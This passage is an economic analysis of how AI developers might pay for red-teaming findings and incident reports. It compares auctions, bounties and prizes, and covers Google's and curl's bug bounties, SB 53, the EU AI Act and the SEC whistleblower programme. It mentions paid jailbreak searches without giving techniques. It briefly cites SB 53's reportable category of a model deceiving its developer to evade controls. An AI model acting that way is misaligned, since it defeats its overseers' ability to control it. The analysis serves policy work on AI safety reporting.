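With only one firm, the auction amounts to offering a fixed price of $4,500. With two, the developer gains $220 more on average than it would by offering a fixed price, because it pays less when both firms are cheap and can still buy when both cost a little over $4,000. But the developer would have to collect sealed bids and might need a trusted third party to certify them, which could easily cost more than $220. With ten firms, the auction's advantage grows to about $490.

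Misjudging the firms' costs also hurts the developer less in an auction than with a fixed price. With two firms and a fixed price of $6,000, the developer always gets its batch but gains only $1,000. If it sets an auction ceiling of $6,000, competition brings the price down and the developer gains $2,330 on average. A fixed price of $2,500 would attract neither firm about three-quarters of the time.

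If firms' costs are similar, an auction saves little and adds complexity. For example, if all costs lie between $2,900 and $3,100, any firm would accept a fixed price of $3,100, and an auction between two firms would save only about $67.

A developer may also want every finding that costs less than it is worth. At a bounty of $450 per finding, A and B would deliver 18 findings for $8,100. If each is worth $700 and none overlap, the developer gains $4,500, compared with $3,000 from an auction that buys only A's batch for $4,000. The bounty does better here because it buys more findings. It also doesn't require the developer to decide in advance how many firms to choose.

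OpenAI's engineers also use the company's own models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities. If a developer could find ten equivalent flaws this way for $2,000, it should not pay an outsider more than that for them, and A would not sell to that developer under either system.

### Racing for a single prize

When only the first successful tester wins a prize, the others go unpaid, and each new entrant lowers everyone's expected winnings. Suppose each tester spends $2,000 looking for a universal jailbreak and has an independent 10% chance of finding one, and the successful testers are equally likely to be first. With a $25,000 prize, five testers can each expect a small profit. A sixth would lower each tester's expected winnings to about $1,950, which is less than the work costs.

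If the prize is $50,000, 22 testers can enter and still expect to cover their costs. The chance that at least one succeeds rises from 41% to 90%, but the developer's average payment rises from about $10,200 to $45,100. The testers spend $44,000 in total, so nearly all of that payment covers the cost of their work, most of which fails.

Hiring the same 22 testers for $2,000 each would cost the developer about as much. With a prize, the developer doesn't have to check that they all make an effort, and it pays nothing if nobody succeeds. But the testers bear all the risk, and those who cannot afford to lose $2,000 will not enter. Testers also sign a non-disclosure agreement, so they may be unable to recover any of their losses by publishing what they learned.

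An auction would be a poor way to buy this kind of search. If the developer hired just the lowest bidder, it would have only a 10% chance of finding the jailbreak. It could choose 22 winners instead, but then it would have to either pay them all for trying, as under a contract, or pay only for success, which would bring back the risk.

### What happened when Google tripled its top reward

Google's experience is the best evidence here on how outsiders respond to higher bounties. In July 2024, it raised the maximum reward for its most important targets (Tier 0) from $31,337 to $101,010, but left the maximum for the lowest tier unchanged. Wang and colleagues compared the 18 months before the change with the six months from July to December. They studied 957 distinct vulnerabilities reported by 487 researchers, and compared the results with two other Google programmes whose rewards stayed the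 same.

Researchers found about 13 more bugs per month after the change, an increase of roughly 37%. But when Wang and colleagues tested for a sudden jump in July 2024, the estimate for all bugs was too uncertain to attribute the increase to the rewards. The evidence was stronger for Tier 0 bugs, which rose by three per month and showed a significant jump in the same test. The comparison programmes had no significant increase in any type of bug.

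Wang and colleagues also calculated elasticities, which divide the percentage change in the number of bugs by the percentage change in the average reward.

| Type of bug | Change in monthly number | Change in average reward | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical severity | +55% | +230% | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| Reports of exceptional quality | +211% | +157% | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |

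The elasticity for Tier 0 was 7.24, but the interval ran from 2.20 to 32.44. Wang and colleagues interpret the high figures as a sign that researchers can find more valuable bugs if paid enough. The interval for exceptional reports is too wide to show whether their number rose faster or slower than the reward.

Raising bounties can be an expensive way to get a larger number of severe bugs. Google received 9.88 severe bugs per month before it raised its rewards, at an average of about $2,292 each, and 15.33 afterwards, at about $7,558 each. Its monthly spending on them rose from about $22,600 to $115,900. If the higher rewards caused the whole increase in bugs, each additional one cost about $17,100, because Google also paid more for bugs it would have received anyway. Some of the extra money may have gone to more valuable bugs, though, since the mix shifted towards the most important targets.

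An auction does not fully avoid this expense, because a truthful auction that buys from more expensive contributors must also pay the cheaper ones more. Google learned something about costs by changing its price, and a developer could do the same without collecting bids.

The higher rewards did not bring in more new researchers each month, but a small group of the newcomers was unusually productive, and experienced researchers moved towards more valuable bugs. Wang and colleagues suggest that professionals look for the best-paid work, while most participants come across bugs incidentally and need only enough money to make writing a report worthwhile.

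The nurse would be an incidental contributor if she had noticed the dosing advice while using the assistant at work. Her bid would then only need to cover the time it takes to write to the developer, so inviting her to bid would mainly add delay. A bounty would suit her better, as long as she can tell whether her finding is in scope.

The study ended before AI tools changed this kind of work, which is partly why Wang and colleagues chose 2024. They warn that other events could still have affected the results.

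### What happened when curl stopped paying

curl is a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its volunteers and staff started paying for reports of security flaws in 2019, and by the time they stopped they had confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000. These were flaws in ordinary software, but the project faced a difficulty that a buyer of red-teaming data would share, since false reports cost little to make and a lot to check.

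For years, more than 15% of the reports to curl's bug bounty described real vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (July 2025) that this share had fallen to about 5%. About 20% of the reports were "AI slop", meaning worthless text from a language model, and Stenberg suspected that AI had misled the people who wrote many of the others. The project ended the bounty on 31 January 2026 and moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub.

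The number of reports then dropped sharply. In March, the project returned to HackerOne because GitHub's system had not worked well for it, but it did not bring back the bounty. By April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% of them were real vulnerabilities (Stenberg, *High-Quality Chaos*, 2026). Nearly all the reporters were using AI, but most of their work was now good.

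These events do not show how much of the junk the bounty caused. The project stopped paying and changed platforms at the same time, so either could explain the drop in February. By the time quality recovered, the AI tools had improved. More than two dozen other open-source projects told Stenberg, in what he called an unscientific poll, that they had seen the same trend. One was Firefox, whose developer, Mozilla, runs a bounty programme. Better tools therefore seem the most likely explanation for most of the recovery.

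The bounty probably does not explain the flood of reports on its own either. In the year before curl ended its bounty, reports to curl rose sharply, but they stayed flat or fell slightly at other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails. Stenberg still suspected that money was a large part of the reason, and the bounty may have attracted more junk reports to curl because curl is so well known.

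The recovery shows that a project can receive many good reports without paying for them. People who find a flaw in curl get public credit, which may help their careers. A developer that keeps findings secret cannot offer the same credit, so it may have to pay more.

Even after the reports improved, the maintainers had more work than they could manage. The project received twice as many reports, and the share that described real vulnerabilities tripled, so it had about six times as many vulnerabilities to fix. Reports that did not describe a vulnerability also rose by almost 80%, although more of these now identified ordinary bugs. The project accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, to give its maintainers a rest. Since late October, it has asked people to post less serious problems publicly so that others can help assess them.

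Stenberg had also considered charging people to submit a report, which would discourage junk much as a deposit would. He decided against it because taking payments from many countries and handling disputes would add work, and because a fee would turn away some people with real findings.

In July 2026, after a flood of AI-generated reports, GitHub limited who could take part in its bug bounty by dividing it into a public and a private programme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). OpenAI also limits its biology programme to people it has approved.

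### Auctioning a defined job

An auction could give the developer less to read, because only the winner delivers anything. Suppose a developer wants 400 conversations in Portuguese about medicines, each graded by a clinician. It could invite five firms it has already vetted, ask each for a price, and read one set of conversations instead of five. The developer knows what it wants and several firms could supply it, but their costs may differ a lot depending on whether they already employ Portuguese-speaking clinicians.

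The vetting is essential because in an open auction, somebody with worthless transcripts could underbid every serious firm. The developer would then spend its time rejecting bad bidders instead of reading bad reports. But vetting also takes time, and it may exclude people like the nurse, who has no record of red-teaming.

The developer could still pay a bounty for anything unexpected that the winner finds. If a firm's work costs $3,000 and it expects to earn $600 in bounties, its best bid is $2,400, whatever the others bid. Bounties favour firms that are good at finding unusual flaws, which the developer presumably wants, but also firms that overestimate how many they will find. One of those might win the job and then lose money on it.

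## Can incident reports be bought in the same way?

A developer cannot order an incident the way it can order 400 conversations in Portuguese, and it cannot replay one as it would a transcript. Only one person may have seen the incident, and that person's main cost in reporting it may have little to do with writing it up.

The bookkeeper whose firm's AI agent paid a supplier twice needs two hours for her report, or about €60 of her time. Suppose her employer does not want strangers to see its payment records, and there is a 5% chance that it will dismiss her for sending them. Dismissal would cost her €30,000, so her expected cost of reporting is €60 + 0.05 × €30,000 = €1,560. Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine American industries and found that people and companies commonly give legal uncertainty and fear of liability as top reasons for not reporting.

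### Which of the auction's assumptions still hold?

An auction needs competing sellers. If the bookkeeper is the only witness, there is no second-lowest bid to determine her payment, so the developer can only set a maximum price, which amounts to offering a bounty.

If the supplier also comes forward, each account makes the other more believable, so the two are not really rivals. Suppose the bookkeeper's report alone is worth €500 to the developer, the supplier's alone is worth €200, and the two together are worth €1,500, while reporting costs each of them less than €200. The developer should buy both. The bookkeeper's critical payment is 1,500 − 200 = €1,300, and the supplier's is 1,500 − 500 = €1,000. A truthful auction would therefore pay €2,300 for reports that are together worth €1,500.

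The bookkeeper also has to know the lowest price she would accept, which depends partly on whether other people report. If the supplier reports too, her employer can't be sure that she did, so she is less likely to lose her job and would accept a lower price. She therefore has no dominant strategy.

Checking quality after delivery is also harder. The payment log may show that the money left twice, but not that the agent rather than a person approved the second invoice. Paying the two witnesses for agreeing, as in peer prediction, would not help much, because they know each other.

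The developer may also be at fault for the incident. Accepting a report creates a record that its system caused a loss, so the developer has a reason to reject good reports even when the price is trivial.

A bounty avoids some of this trouble, but it can still change what people do before they report.

### Causing an incident in order to sell it

Suppose the developer wants to reach people like the bookkeeper and offers €2,000 for each confirmed double payment. The owner of another small firm, who has no job to lose, asks a friendly supplier to send one invoice in two formats. The agent pays both, and the supplier returns the second payment. The bank fees come to €50, the owner spends €60 worth of time on the report, and there is a 10% chance of a €4,000 fine. The expected cost is €510, so the owner gains €1,490 on average.

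The report would pass most checks, because the agent really did pay twice. The developer would have to pay no more than €510 to make the scheme unprofitable, but the bookkeeper needs at least €1,560, so no single price would both attract her report and deter the owner's.

The owner's trick would be good red-teaming if it were done on a test account. A developer could encourage such demonstrations by paying as much for them as for the incidents they imitate. But the developer would learn nothing from them about how often agents pay twice in ordinary use, and that information is a large part of a real incident report's value.

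### Waiting for the damage

Now suppose the developer pays €500 for a report of a near miss and €3,000 for a report of a loss. On Monday, the bookkeeper sees that the agent has scheduled a second payment for Friday. She can cancel it and sell the near-miss report for €500. If she keeps quiet, the payment has a 30% chance of going through. Otherwise, a colleague notices it and claims the €500.

Waiting earns her 0.3 × €3,000 = €900 on average. For an extra €400, she exposes her firm to an average loss of 0.3 × €7,400 = €2,220.

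Paying the same price for near misses as for losses would remove her reason to wait, but near misses are far more common. Wei and Heim cite one estimate from healthcare of up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. At €3,000 each, 300 near misses would cost the developer €900,000. The price would therefore have to be low, perhaps too low to persuade anyone whose job is at risk to report.

### Selling silence

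The developer may also have to outbid the organisation where the incident happened. Suppose a clerk knows that a hospital's AI assistant mixed up two patients' records. If the clerk reports it, the hospital faces an extra 20% chance of a €100,000 claim, so it would pay up to €20,000 to prevent the report.

The developer offers a bounty of €4,000 for the report. If the clerk and the hospital split the €16,000 gain from a secret deal equally, the clerk gets 4,000 + ½ × 16,000 = €12,000, and the developer gets no report. Raising the bounty to €10,000 raises the clerk's payment to €15,000, but the developer still gets no report unless it offers more than €20,000.

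Buying silence costs more when several people know about an incident. If any of three clerks could claim an €8,000 bounty by reporting first, the hospital would have to pay each of them more than €8,000 to stay quiet, or more than €24,000 in total.

Wei and Heim note that manufacturers in other industries have used confidential settlements and court orders to keep product defects from the public. A developer's own bounty can have the same effect if it forbids the seller from telling anyone else.

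### What firms do with their own incidents

Companies that use or build AI systems know about far more incidents than any single employee does. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) explains why they rarely share them. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, and had hoped that companies and governments would build their own collections and exchange data. After eight years, this has not happened as McGregor hoped.

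The main obstacle for companies is that anyone who sues them can use a frank account of what went wrong as evidence. McGregor points to a March 2026 trial in which a jury found Meta and Google liable over social media addiction, while about 2,000 other lawsuits awaited the result. Many companies instead collect complaints, bug reports and flagged model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes without calling anything a harm.

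Legal exposure would also distort an auction among companies. The firms with the least to fear from a lawsuit could ask the lowest prices, so the developer would tend to buy reports of incidents that caused no embarrassment. This is the same adverse selection problem as before, except that the auction favors low severity instead of low quality.

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, suggest giving developers access to others' safety information only if they contribute their own. This exchange avoids putting a price on each incident, but a developer could hand over trivial reports and still receive everyone else's. The paper also proposes that developers pay a sum in advance and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith, though somebody would have to judge whether they had.

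### Duties to report

A law can require a report without finding a price for it. Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, developers of the most computationally expensive models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law covers four kinds of incident:

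- death or injury resulting from unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves
- death or injury caused by loss of control of a model
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

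Only the last can be a near miss. The bookkeeper's €7,400 is nowhere near the threshold.

The penalty for failing to report is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. If disclosing an incident would lead to $5 million in lawsuits, the penalty alone would not be enough to make a developer report it, even if the state were certain to find out.

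The duty could also discourage a developer from buying reports. Once it buys and confirms an account of a critical safety incident, it has discovered the incident and must report it within 15 days.

The public can also use the state's reporting portal, run by Cal OES, but the office has to review only the developers' reports. Cal OES must publish its first anonymised summary by 1 January 2027. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

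Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a company that provides a high-risk system has 15 days to tell national authorities about a serious incident, but only 10 days after a death and 2 days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. But an amending law in July 2026 postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and 2 August 2028 for those in products covered by other EU safety laws.

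The postponed provisions are sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, so Article 73 is not among them. But those sections include the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 probably has little practical effect until they apply. Even then, an agent that pays a building firm's invoices is unlikely to count as high-risk.

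According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, developers of general-purpose models who sign the EU's code of practice make a separate commitment to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on severity. They also commit to giving users and other outsiders a clear way to report incidents to them.

Legal duties do produce reports. In one analysis cited by Wei and Heim, about 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's central database came from device manufacturers required to file them. But companies look for gaps in such duties. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies then didn't report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this gap, consumer complaints about breaches were later 13.1% lower.

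### Protection instead of payment

The Aviation Safety Reporting System makes it less risky for people in American aviation to report incidents. It has received more than two million voluntary reports since 1975. NASA runs the system, although the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is the regulator. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA cannot use the reports to penalise anyone, with certain exceptions.

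Protection from penalties has an advantage over cash, because it is worth nothing to someone with nothing to report. It gives a pilot who strayed from an assigned altitude a reason to admit it, without paying anyone to invent a story. It would do less for the bookkeeper, who fears her employer rather than a regulator.

Copying the system has proved difficult. NASA also runs a version for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join. Competition discourages them from sharing information, and the industry has almost no labour unions, which help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes.

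SB 53 protects employees from retaliation only if their work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It also bars developers from signing contracts that stop these employees from disclosing a catastrophic danger to the authorities, which makes the employees' silence harder to buy. Outside evaluators get no such protection, as Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out.

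### A share of later sanctions

The whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the closest existing case of paying for information according to its later value. Someone who voluntarily provides original information that leads to sanctions of more than $1 million receives 10% to 30% of what the SEC collects. Nobody bids, and the SEC does not have to value a tip when it arrives.

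The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025, around 12,000 of them from two people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). It awarded more than $60 million to 48 people and turned down 275, so about 15% of people who received a final decision got an award. A new tip has a much smaller chance, probably well under 1%, because most tips never lead to a successful case.

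Awards also vary widely from year to year. In 2024, the SEC awarded over $255 million to 47 people, but about $98 million of that went to two of them, according to the law firm Phillips & Cohen.

Whistleblowers have to wait for an investigation, a judgment or order, collection of the money and a review of their claim. The SEC's report does not give an average time, but its accounts show that some people wait even after winning an award. The SEC paid whistleblowers about $170 million in 2025, so most of that money must have come from awards made in earlier years. In one case it granted an award but paid nothing because it had collected nothing from the offender.

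Suppose an engineer at an AI company thinks a tip has a 5% chance of leading to $10 million in sanctions, of which the engineer would receive 20% after five years. The expected award is $100,000, or about $62,000 today at a 10% interest rate. If reporting is likely to cost the engineer $150,000 in lost pay, the expected award does not cover the loss.

The SEC has rules against some of the perverse incentives described above. In 2025, it reduced eight awards because the whistleblower had waited unreasonably long, and four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. But a sole whistleblower who qualifies must receive at least 10% of the sanctions, so the SEC can at most cut the award from 30% to 10%. Anyone who expects the sanctions to more than triple can still gain by waiting, unless somebody else reports first.

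The SEC has less reason than a developer to reject good information, because it pays awards from a fund financed by offenders' penalties, while a developer would be spending its own money.

This model works only when somebody has broken a law and can pay. The agent's double payment probably broke no law, and a near miss rarely leads to a sanction. SB 53 offers no awards. Even if it copied the SEC's rules, a single violation would not qualify for an award on its own, because the maximum penalty of $1 million does not exceed the SEC's threshold.

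### Where a modest payment could help

That leaves many small losses and near misses that no law requires anyone to report. Voluntary reports of them are few and uneven. Wei and Heim observe that most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society, and that such databases often lack the information needed to learn from an incident. A bookkeeper with a payment log could supply some of that information, but she would now have to spend two hours and risk her job without being paid.

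Payment works better when combined with confidentiality. If hiding her identity from her employer cuts the developer's risk of dismissal from 5% to 0.5%, her expected cost falls from €1,560 to €210. A price of €300 would then cover her cost but not the owner's €510 cost of staging incidents.

The developer, or an intermediary, still needs to know who is reporting. If reports were fully anonymous, the owner's chance of being caught might fall from 10% to 2%, and staging an incident would cost only €190. Any price that attracted the bookkeeper would then also attract the owner. Wei and Heim list whether reporting is open, confidential or anonymous as one of seven dimensions on which reporting systems differ. Confidential reporting looks like the best choice for paid reports.

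Their other dimensions are the system's goal, who submits and receives reports, the type of incident, how close it came to harm, whether reporting is compulsory, and what happens afterwards. They distinguish between learning from incidents and holding companies accountable for them, and find that few systems do both, because people will not report to a body that might fine them. A buyer that wants to learn should therefore use an intermediary with no power to punish, as aviation does. It should also pay the same price for reports of near misses as for reports of losses.

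One price will not suit every seller. A hospital clerk who has been offered €20,000 to stay silent will not sell a report for €300, and raising everyone's price enough to persuade the clerk would make staged invoices profitable again. For serious incidents, legal duties to report and protection for witnesses matter more than a higher bounty.

A developer that wants to know how often its agent fails could pay firms for access to their logs instead of paying for incident reports. Suppose 500 randomly chosen firms each receive €20 a month to let an auditor check their payment logs, whether or not anything goes wrong. No firm would gain by causing a failure or waiting for a larger one. But this would cost €120,000 a year, and if one firm in 100 has a double payment each year, the auditor would find about five.
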